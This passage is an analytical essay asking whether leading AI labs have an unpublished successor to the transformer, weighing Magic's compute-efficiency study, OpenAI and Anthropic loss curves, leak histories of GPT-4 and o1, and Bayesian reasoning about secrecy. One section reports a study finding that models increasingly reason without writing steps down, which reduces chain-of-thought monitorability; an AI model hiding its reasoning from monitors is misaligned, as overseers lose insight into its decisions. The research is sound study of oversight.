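Methods spread through people as well as papers. Researchers change employers, and Lambert says people in Silicon Valley accept that employees discuss their labs' latest technical secrets with friends. Epoch adds that just knowing something is possible encourages rivals to work out how to do it. Within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, academics with little public information built a protein-structure system that scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch had also heard, second-hand, that Anthropic reproduced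 OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the announcement. Even if a lab could copy a method instantly, it would still need a new training run, which might take three months.

A lag of four to nine months is about what one would expect if rivals need a few months to understand an advance and a few more to train with it. In that case, closed labs would always have some unpublished methods, but not many old ones. Closed labs can also read Moonshot's papers on linear attention and use the method themselves, so their designs should be at least about as good as the best published ones.

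This history only includes secrets that got out, though. Anyone using o1 could tell that it reasoned before answering, which gave rivals a good idea of what to copy. Users can't detect a new kind of layer that way. Outsiders learned of the reported loop in GPT-6 Astra, for example, from a news story. A new architecture could therefore stay secret longer than the reasoning method did, although employees who change jobs would still take the knowledge with them.

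### Magic's fiftyfold saving

The most serious counterexample comes from Magic, a developer of coding agents that is much smaller than the big labs. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reported that the company's pretraining recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computation. Magic used 1.6×10²³ operations, half as many as GPT-3, and spent about $0.5 million.

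Magic compared base models by their loss on text they had not trained on. Loss per token is a poor basis for comparison because models divide text into tokens differently, so Magic used bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the size of the text in bytes. For example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of one half has a loss of one bit per token, or 0.25 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes.

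The texts included private code from Magic and other start-ups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic removed any document that overlapped with its own training data. It then fitted a curve to its models' losses and used it to estimate how much computation its recipe would need to match DeepSeek's loss.

| Text (bits per byte, lower is better) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7×10²⁴ operations | Magic, 1.6×10²³ operations | Magic, 1.6×10²⁴ operations | Magic's saving at DeepSeek's loss |
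|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 times |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 times |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 times |

The larger Magic model cost about $4 million and beat every open base model Magic tested. According to Magic's curves, reaching the same loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million.

Magic credits the saving to tens of changes in the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Because such gains multiply, forty changes that each improve efficiency by 10% would together improve it by a factor of 45. To test each change, Magic trained three models, the largest using 100 times as much computation as the smallest, and kept the change if a curve fitted to the results suggested that it would help at large scale. Many changes that improved tiny models failed this test. Every few weeks,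 the company tried the accumulated recipe at a tenth of full scale. By Magic's own measure, its September 2026 recipe was 505 times as efficient as its late 2024 recipe, which had been well behind DeepSeek's.

Magic's efficiency advantage depends on the kind of text and the model it is compared with. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the advantage was 47 times on code but only 15 times on mathematical reasoning. Against Kimi K2, it ranged from 31 to 58 times across the three kinds of text. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which would reduce Magic's advantage over K3 to between 12 and 23 times. Magic also chose its training data to suit coding and AI research, and gave less priority to subjects such as local news and sport.

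A good base model needs further training to become a good product. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the Magic model that matches DeepSeek's loss solved 31% of a private set of competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 65%. Magic's larger model reached 72%, close to Kimi K3's 75%, but GPT-6 Astra solved every problem. The other companies presumably spent far more on reinforcement learning.

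DeepSeek's base model and Magic's smaller one have the same loss on private code, so the lag between them is zero. But Magic's recipe needs 48 times less computation, so the formula gives it a private advantage of 48. The original inference fails here, because someone who saw only the losses would have concluded that neither company had better methods.

Magic doesn't describe its network's layers, so we can't rule out an unusual design. But it attributes the saving to many improvements rather than a new kind of system. If a small company can get this far ahead of published methods, a large lab with more chips and researchers might have done so too, perhaps while still training transformers.

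There is some reason to doubt that the large labs have an advantage of this size. If progress is tenfold a year, a fiftyfold advantage would put them 20 months ahead with equal computation, but open models trail by no more than about ten months even on private tests. For a fiftyfold advantage to fit that gap, open developers would need a sevenfold boost from closed models' outputs, or the closed labs would have to use less computation than their open rivals or keep much better models to themselves. Magic also cites a figure for one closed lab, Meta, whose Muse Spark gained a factor of 3.3 over Kimi K2, only 1.3 times K3's gain. But Meta is not the leading lab, and no comparable figure exists for Claude, Gemini or GPT-6.

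### Measuring the advantage directly

Magic's method could settle much of this if closed labs took part. An evaluator such as AISI would collect code, papers and worked problems written after every participating lab had finished gathering its training data, and keep them private. Each lab would run several of its base models on this text, including its best unreleased one, and report the bits per byte and training computation for each. The evaluator could use the resulting curves to publish how many times more computation the best open recipe needs than each lab does to reach the same loss. This would measure the gap in computation directly instead of converting it from months, and tuning to public benchmarks would have little effect on the result.

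The comparison needs a complete open recipe. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, and the institute published its pretraining data, training logs, code and intermediate versions. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 2.1×10²⁴ operations. About 10 trillion of the project's pretraining tokens are synthetic, which means other models wrote or rewrote them. Labs would have to report what share of their own text is synthetic and which models produced it, because a lab can get help from another company's model during pretraining as well as afterwards.

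A large saving could come from the network or from the data and training methods. To find out which, a lab could train its own design and a standard transformer on the same data, with 10²³ operations each. At the chip prices used earlier, both runs together would cost about $280,000. Suppose the lab's full recipe is 50 times as efficient as the open one. If it is still 40 times as efficient with a standard transformer, most of the gain comes from the data and training methods. If it is only twice as efficient, the lab has a much better architecture than anything published.

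## Whether faster progress in pretraining points to a hidden architecture

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released the pretraining loss of their models over several years, including models not yet on sale. Neither disclosed how much computation went into each model, which such a comparison also needs. Pretraining loss at OpenAI began to fall much faster in early 2026. A new architecture could have caused this, but so could several more ordinary changes.

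### The bend in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed, held-out sample of its own code. On November 22, Pachocki published the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). For later models, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not yet released. As a geometric mean, the probability assigned to the correct token was about 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

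Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight lines to these points, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With so few points the ratio is uncertain, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range as four to ten times. METR found the speed-up striking because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under those laws, if computation grows at a steady rate, loss falls by the same percentage each year, and so by a smaller amount each time.

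The flat stretch before the bend is just as odd. Nearly all of the earlier fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and dates the improvement from GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 from early 2025, so the first part of the 2026 fall only regained a level OpenAI had already reached. Research may still have continued while the loss was flat. OpenAI charged less for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, so it may have been using its improvements to make models cheaper at the same loss.

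It helps to convert the fall into computation. Under the 2020 scaling law described earlier, loss is proportional to *C*^−0.05, so

$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}}=\left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)^{20}=\left(\frac{0.904}{0.761}\right)^{20}\approx 31$$

Getting from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra should therefore take 31 times as much computation, the same computation used 31 times as efficiently, or some combination of the two. This factor depends heavily on the exponent, which OpenAI hasn't published for this test. An exponent of 0.07 gives a factor of 12, and 0.03 gives about 310.

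Several things could supply a factor of that size, and each has other consequences that someone with the right data could check:

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Loss falls in step with the computation used for each model |
| Repaired pretraining after a stall | One lab's curve bends sharply, and the lab catches up with its rivals without leaving them far behind |
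| Many ordinary improvements arriving together | Efficiency rises through many small changes, none of which explains most of the gain |
| Better data | An old network trained on the new data gets most of the gain |
| A new architecture | The new network beats the old one on the same data with the same computation |
| A measurement artefact | The bend shrinks or disappears on other kinds of text |

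### Larger runs after a two-year stall

Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training computation in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4×10²⁶ operations. That is 47 times the figure for GPT-4. Starting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91, the scaling law predicts a loss of 0.75 for a run of that size. OpenAI measured 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months after GPT-6 Astra. The size of the run alone could therefore explain the whole fall in loss since GPT-4.

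The close match is partly luck. The estimate comes from outsiders and covers all of a model's training, not just pretraining. GPT-4.5 also fits the law badly. The MIT study of "secret sauce" estimated that GPT-4.5's training took 4×10²⁷ operations, for which the law predicts a loss of 0.70. The actual loss was 0.876. That estimate is at least four times anything in Epoch's database and is probably too high, but even for a run ten times the size of GPT-4's, the law predicts 0.81. Either OpenAI got much less from computation in early 2025 than the law predicts, or the law is a poor guide to this test.

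If OpenAI was getting poor returns then, the bend is easier to understand. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that METR should have included this explanation in its report. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once, and Spud appeared almost exactly where METR's line bends. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, and gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. That leaves time for OpenAI to fix its problems, apply its saved-up research, and then use chips it already had for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last.

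gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat. That seems right, because the explanation relies only on events that people had already reported for other reasons. Its weak point is that "common knowledge" about a secretive company is mostly rumour, and Brockman had a product to promote.

### How much saved-up research could add

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how quickly ordinary improvements accumulate. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.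 The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a gain of 1.9 times a year.

At that pace, two years of saved-up research would give a factor of 3.5, and OpenAI would then have needed about nine times as much computation to reach the factor of 31. Computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, so a lab that had skipped two years of growth could catch up by increasing its computation 18-fold. On these figures, gw's explanation more than accounts for the fall.

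The calculation extrapolates a long way, since Patel and Han's runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations. They warn that carefully selecting data may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from messier data. They also think new model designs have helped mainly by making large runs possible, because they keep training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their figure of 3.7 would not include that benefit.

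Some improvements also become more valuable as models grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixtures of experts improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A lab that resumed scaling after a pause would get the larger benefit from methods it had known for years, and its loss would drop without any new discovery. A gain of 31 times also doesn't require one large idea, since Magic's reported fiftyfold saving came from tens of small changes.

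### What a new architecture would look like

If Hestness and colleagues were right that architecture mostly shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope, a single change of architecture should usually cause one drop in loss, after which the loss would improve at its old pace. OpenAI's loss instead kept falling from one model to the next through 2026. An architecture with a steeper scaling curve could produce this pattern, but so could a series of larger training runs.

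The known alternatives are also much too weak. Moonshot's linear attention gave a 1.16-fold gain in matched experiments. By the scaling law, adopting it would have lowered GPT-4o's loss from 0.904 to about 0.897. Adding Attention Residuals, Kimi K3's other main structural change, would have lowered it to about 0.887. OpenAI would need an architecture far better than anything published to reach 0.761.

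OpenAI could have moved its main models to a hybrid at any time without a visible effect on its loss curve, because a fall of 0.007 is too small to see next to the changes of 2026. The main benefit of a hybrid is that it handles long texts with fewer computing resources, which loss doesn't measure.

The reported loop in GPT-6 Astra came too late to explain the faster fall, which began with GPT-5.3, before Astra appeared in September. OpenAI might have used loops in earlier models too, but no one has reported it. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He would be less likely to put it that way if OpenAI had already made a major breakthrough in 2026.

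The chart is better evidence about the training goal. OpenAI compares all its models, including the unreleased one, by how much probability they give the next token. A diffusion language model is trained on a different task, so this measure would suit it badly. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, lists diffusion among the changes that could make pretraining loss look worse without making the finished model worse. So OpenAI's best unreleased model on the chart is probably a next-token predictor. OpenAI could have left a diffusion model off the chart, but that model could not explain the bend.

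### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI tests its models only on code, and developers now emphasise code more in training. A model that has studied more code will predict code better even if it has improved at nothing else. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) also names the share of code in the training mix as a likely source of future gains.

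Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If, for illustration, the new tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.861 in GPT-4's tokens. The flat period would then look less flat and the bend less sharp, but the bend would remain, because the tokenizer changed in 2024 and the faster fall came in 2026.

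Another possibility is that OpenAI's models wrote part of the test sample, since AI now writes much of the code at leading labs. Later models from the same family might then predict the sample unusually well. This would be hard to check from outside.

Ivanov tested Ord's objection indirectly with open-weight models. He measured their losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were closely correlated, and his main result was nearly the same whichever he used. This makes it less likely that code is a misleading test in general, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI in particular changed its training mix in early 2026.

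### Anthropic's curve and Google's account

The best check on OpenAI's figures is data from another lab. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable, but their rates of change are worth comparing.

According to 机器之心, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024, and three versions of Claude Sonnet stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, Opus 5.5 reached 0.243 in September, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, reached 0.237. Three internal models had lower losses than released models of about the same date, with 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

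| | Fall per year, earlier period | Fall per year, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by METR's fit | 0.022 (2% of the starting loss) | 0.156 (17%) |
| Anthropic, up to the November internal model | 0.018 (6%) | 0.043 (17%) |

The Anthropic rates run from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. They are calculated from a few data points and use release dates, which can come months after a model is finished. Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of about 2.4, not seven, and by less if only released models count, although 机器之心 describes its curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. The two labs' recent rates are similar, but OpenAI's earlier rate was much slower.

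That fits a lab repairing its pretraining better than it fits a discovery only OpenAI has made. A far better architecture should also have put OpenAI well ahead. On the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's model in the public one, so the ranking may be unfair to OpenAI, but OpenAI is clearly not far ahead.

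Larger runs explain less of Anthropic's progress. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he credits much of the recent gain to better algorithms and says Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the totals include reinforcement learning. If McCandlish's figure and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra are both right, some leading Claude models were trained with less than a ninth of Astra's computation.

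This is the strongest evidence so far that a closed lab has valuable unpublished methods. But "algorithms" can include data selection, optimizers and training schedules as well as architecture, and McCandlish doesn't say which mattered. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, points out that "most" allows the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶. He guesses that new methods in 2026 contributed about a factor of three. He also thinks both labs keep training existing base models, and that Fable 5.2 may be Fable 5 with more pretraining. If so, the fall from 0.250 to 0.237 came from training the same network further and isn't evidence of a new architecture.

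Google has published no comparable curve. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress. Its Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. According to The News International, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer at the end of November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Neither account mentions a new architecture. A company that had one might keep quiet about it, but both explanations would also fit a lab that only trained bigger and better transformers.

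### What loss leaves out

Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so two finished models with the same loss can differ greatly. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's comparison:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own test) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
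| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, even though its base model was clearly better.

Ivanov estimated how much such gains matter over time. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted

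$$\text{ECI} = a - b\,L + 6.9\,t$$

where *L* is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and *t* is the finished model's release date in years. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. Two models with equally good base models, released a year apart, would differ by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (35% to 75%).

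About half of the progress in open models therefore came from something other than lower loss, mainly training after pretraining. If closed labs are similar, a jump in a finished model's abilities is weak evidence of a better base network. Faster improvement in loss also doesn't guarantee an equal speedup in abilities, since METR found that capability scores had not sped up as much as OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places an earlier acceleration in capabilities around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat, though one of its four measures, based on WeirdML's machine-learning puzzles, showed no acceleration.

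An architecture could help in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. In Moonshot's experiments, the hybrid improved faster than the transformer during reinforcement learning in mathematics. A design that made long attempts cheaper would also let a lab do more reinforcement learning for the same money.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Better pretraining may explain why recent models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A model that predicts text better can apparently do more within a single pass through its layers. Latent-reasoning designs would have the same effect, so some outsiders might also take this change as a sign of a new architecture.

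Since OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026, its models should have become better at unwritten reasoning whatever their architecture, so this ability alone isn't a sign of a new design. It could be a sign if a model reasoned much better without written steps than its loss would predict, because a loop adds computation inside each pass. Someone with OpenAI's data could plot unwritten reasoning against loss for every base model and see whether GPT-6 Astra lies above the trend line.

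### The figures that would decide it

The published data suggest that OpenAI's faster progress came from larger runs, repaired pretraining and saved-up improvements, and that Anthropic's came from more efficient methods. Better data was probably one of the improvements at both labs. A measurement artefact may have exaggerated the bend in OpenAI's curve, but it is unlikely to have created all of it, since Anthropic's loss also fell faster on a different test. A new architecture may have contributed, but both curves can be explained without one, and the effects of minor architectural changes would be too small to see.

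Knowing how much computation each model used in pretraining would narrow this down the most. Raschka has asked OpenAI for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. If GPT-6.2 Astra took 31 times as much as GPT-4o, the extra computation would be enough to explain the fall. If it took only three times as much, better methods would have to account for the remaining factor of ten.

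To show which methods produced the faster progress in pretraining, a lab would need to report loss in bits per byte on several kinds of text and identify which models are continuations of earlier ones. It would also need to compare its old and new networks on the same data, at two or more sizes because of the effect Davidson describes.

Labs usually keep training computation secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledges that disclosing even Anthropic's rough figure had a downside. But the full numbers might not have to be public. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could compare the runs and publish only how much of the gain came from computation, data and the network.

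## How much the absence of a public alternative proves

No public evidence shows that a leading lab has a design far better than the transformer, and ordinary causes can account for the faster progress in pretraining. The lack of public evidence supports some people's conclusion that there is no such design, but only to the extent that a real one would probably have come to light by now.

### Bayes' rule applied to silence

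Let *p* be the probability someone gives to a hidden alternative before taking the silence into account, and *h* the probability that a real alternative would have stayed hidden. Suppose that only a product, a paper or a detailed leak would break the silence, so that silence is certain if there is nothing to reveal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden alternative given silence is

$$P(\text{alternative}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)}$$

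If *p* is 10% and *h* is 50%, then of 1,000 imagined labs, 100 have an alternative and 50 of those hide it. The silent labs are those 50 and the 900 with no alternative, so the probability that a silent lab has one is 50 in 950, or about 5%, down from 10%. If *h* is 90%, the probability falls only to 90 in 990, or about 9%.

The longer an alternative would have had to stay hidden, the more its absence from public view should count against its existence. A 50% chance of staying hidden for a year corresponds to a 5.6% chance of exposure each month. If that rate continued for a second year, *h* would fall to 25% and the estimate to under 3%. A 90% chance of staying hidden for a year corresponds to a monthly rate of only 0.9%, and the estimate would still be above 8% after two years.

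These numbers are invented, but past secrets give some idea of what *h* might be.

### GPT-4's mixture of experts

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave almost no details of its design.

Outsiders immediately began guessing at GPT-4's architecture. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied published scaling laws to a chart in OpenAI's report and estimated that a conventional model with GPT-4's loss would have needed about 60 times as much text as was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. It therefore speculated that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts.

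On June 20, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Soumith Chintala of Meta supported the leaked claim the same day, and Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI for Microsoft's Bing, had hinted at it the day before. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) gives the total as 1.76 trillion parameters.

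On July 10, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published a much fuller account, based on many sources. They also argued that GPT-4's speed and price revealed its design. A conventional model has to read all its parameters from memory for every token, and a fast reader reads about 33 tokens a second. By their calculation, even eight H100 chips couldn't run a conventional trillion-parameter model that fast. Yet OpenAI served GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, so they concluded that it must use only some of its parameters for each token. The argument works only if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, which Patel and Wong knew from their sources. Someone who knew only the speed and price could have concluded that it was a smaller conventional model.

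Patel and Wong add that their publication had outlined the design on January 24, 2023, before GPT-4 came out. If so, the first hint appeared about five months after training ended, and a specific leak followed about ten months after training ended. OpenAI never officially disclosed the design. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that the company has not published parameter counts for GPT-4 or its successors.

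A mixture of experts was easy to leak because researchers already knew the idea, so Hotz could convey it in one sentence. A source would find it harder to convey a new kind of layer, but could still reveal that one existed.

### From Q* to R1

OpenAI's reasoning method came out in stages. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* dates the breakthrough to 2023, when researchers combined the existing ideas of language models, reinforcement learning and extra computation when the model answers.

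The name Q* became public on November 22, 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*). One source told Reuters that the Q* project could solve grade-school mathematics problems and that some at OpenAI thought it might lead to human-level AI. The report didn't explain how Q* worked.

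The next big leak came in July 2024, when Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* described the project under its new name. Two people had seen demonstrations earlier that year, according to the longer text in StratNews Global's *OpenAI Working On Models With Advanced Reasoning Capabilities*. One source said the method changed a model after pretraining, and that how it worked was closely guarded even inside the company.

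Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) noted that eight months after the rumours of a breakthrough, OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o and human reasoning was still "somewhere on the horizon". A reader might well have concluded that the rumours had little basis. On September 12, OpenAI released o1-preview, which Metz (2024) reported was Strawberry.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a chain of thought, and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. The post didn't give the algorithm, and OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" among other reasons for hiding it.

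DeepSeek (2025) published a working recipe in January 2025, four months later. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each one a reward *r*. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For example, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right answers get +1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. With this method, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics test. OpenAI had reported 74% for o1.

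People dispute how independent this rediscovery was. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model learned from web text, which includes AI-generated material. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, couldn't rule out copying but thought other groups' replications showed that the recipe worked without it. Even if DeepSeek copied nothing, it knew from o1 that the approach worked, which rivals don't learn from an unreleased system.

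The rumours about Q* were right that OpenAI had a major secret, but it was a training method rather than the new network that many readers of the first reports might have imagined. DeepSeek got its results by further training an existing transformer. OpenAI's o1 has the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, which suggests that it used the same base model.

### Why the known cases mislead

Google's method for generating text in blocks by diffusion and the reported loop in GPT-6 Astra, both covered earlier in this history, are two more such cases.

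| Secret | Existed by | First public sign | How the method came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's mixture of experts | August 2022 | January 2023 | Leaks in June and July 2023 |
| OpenAI's reasoning method | 2023 | November 2023, by leak | Product in September 2024, DeepSeek's recipe in January 2025 |
| Google's block diffusion | June 2023 | 2025 | Rediscovery by other groups in 2025, Google's open model in 2026 |
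| Loop in GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | September 2026, by leak | OpenAI has not published it |

Some public sign of the secrets behind OpenAI's main products appeared within about a year. Signs of Google's diffusion method, which mattered less commercially, took about two years to appear.

The record contains only secrets that came out, so it can't support Cloutier and colleagues' claim that "nothing stays secret forever". Suppose a lab had ten secrets, of which four leaked within a year and six are still hidden. A historian would find only the four that leaked, and might put *h* close to zero when it was really 60%. The bias is worst for recent years, because the secrets that take longest to emerge haven't come out yet. The delays in the table are therefore probably shorter than the typical delay.

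### What brings secrets out and what keeps them in

A promising idea becomes harder to keep secret as it gets more expensive to develop. OpenAI had to divert staff and chips from other work to build o1, and TechCrunch reports that researchers there won such resources by showing company leaders a breakthrough. More people learn about the idea with each demonstration, and some of them later leave. Meta, for example, hired five of the 21 researchers behind o1. Fortune (2026) reports that two more AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, recently left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, as John Jumper did.

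Hiring and published papers can also hint at what a lab is building. Cloutier and colleagues think that a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning, together with OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown, pointed to o1 before it appeared. But an important hire is much easier to identify once the product exists, so it is hard to tell today what Noam Shazeer's move will lead to.

Investors give executives a reason to hint at breakthroughs, but also a reason to protect them. Google's investors worried that it had lost its early lead to OpenAI, and DeepMind became central to the company's commercial plans. According to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind then introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved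 publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind also blocks some papers entirely, including those with sensitive information about Gemini. According to joshuaberkowitz.us's summary, DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the rules help researchers by settling early what they can publish.

One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." If that is right, the lack of a Google paper on a successor to the transformer is very weak evidence in 2026 that Google doesn't have one. It would have been stronger evidence in 2019, when someone could reasonably have expected Google to publish a successor because it had published the transformer. The papers that do appear may even be a biased sample, since Google's publication rules hold back the work that matters most to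 Gemini. Google kept publishing on Titans under these rules, which is a weak sign that it doesn't see Titans as Gemini's replacement.

Labs also hold finished models for months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Epoch AI points out that a lab could reserve its strongest models for itself or chosen customers.

### The argument that someone would have found it

One could argue that any much better design would already have turned up. Thousands of researchers have looked for one since the transformer was introduced in 2017, and large companies could afford teams for both scaling and new designs. The scaling teams produced nearly all the famous results.

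The absence of a public alternative is a good reason to doubt that there are better designs that are easy to think of and clearly superior in small experiments. How strongly it counts against other designs depends on how hard people have searched. Suppose a better design exists and five labs each have a 10% chance per year of finding it. The chance that all five would miss it for nine years is 0.9⁴⁵, or about 1%. If each lab's chance were 1% per year, they would all miss it 64% of the time. Most published experiments on alternatives have been tiny compared with a flagship model's training run, so the lower rate may be closer to the truth for designs that show their advantage only at large scale. The searches also aren't independent if the labs all favour ideas that suit the same chips.

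Large gains have gone unnoticed before. The ingredients of OpenAI's reasoning method were public for years before anyone combined them successfully. Magic's fiftyfold saving, if it holds up in wider use, means the best open recipes of 2026 were still far from efficient. Researchers may also find a slightly better design and not adopt it, because a gain of a few percent may not justify switching.

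The argument is also weaker against a hidden alternative than against an undiscovered one. If the labs search well enough that they would have found a better design, and they no longer publish their most valuable work, one of them could already have the design and be keeping it secret. Whether there was a better design to find affects *p* in Bayes' rule but not *h*, which depends only on the chance of exposure.

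### Testing a closed model from outside

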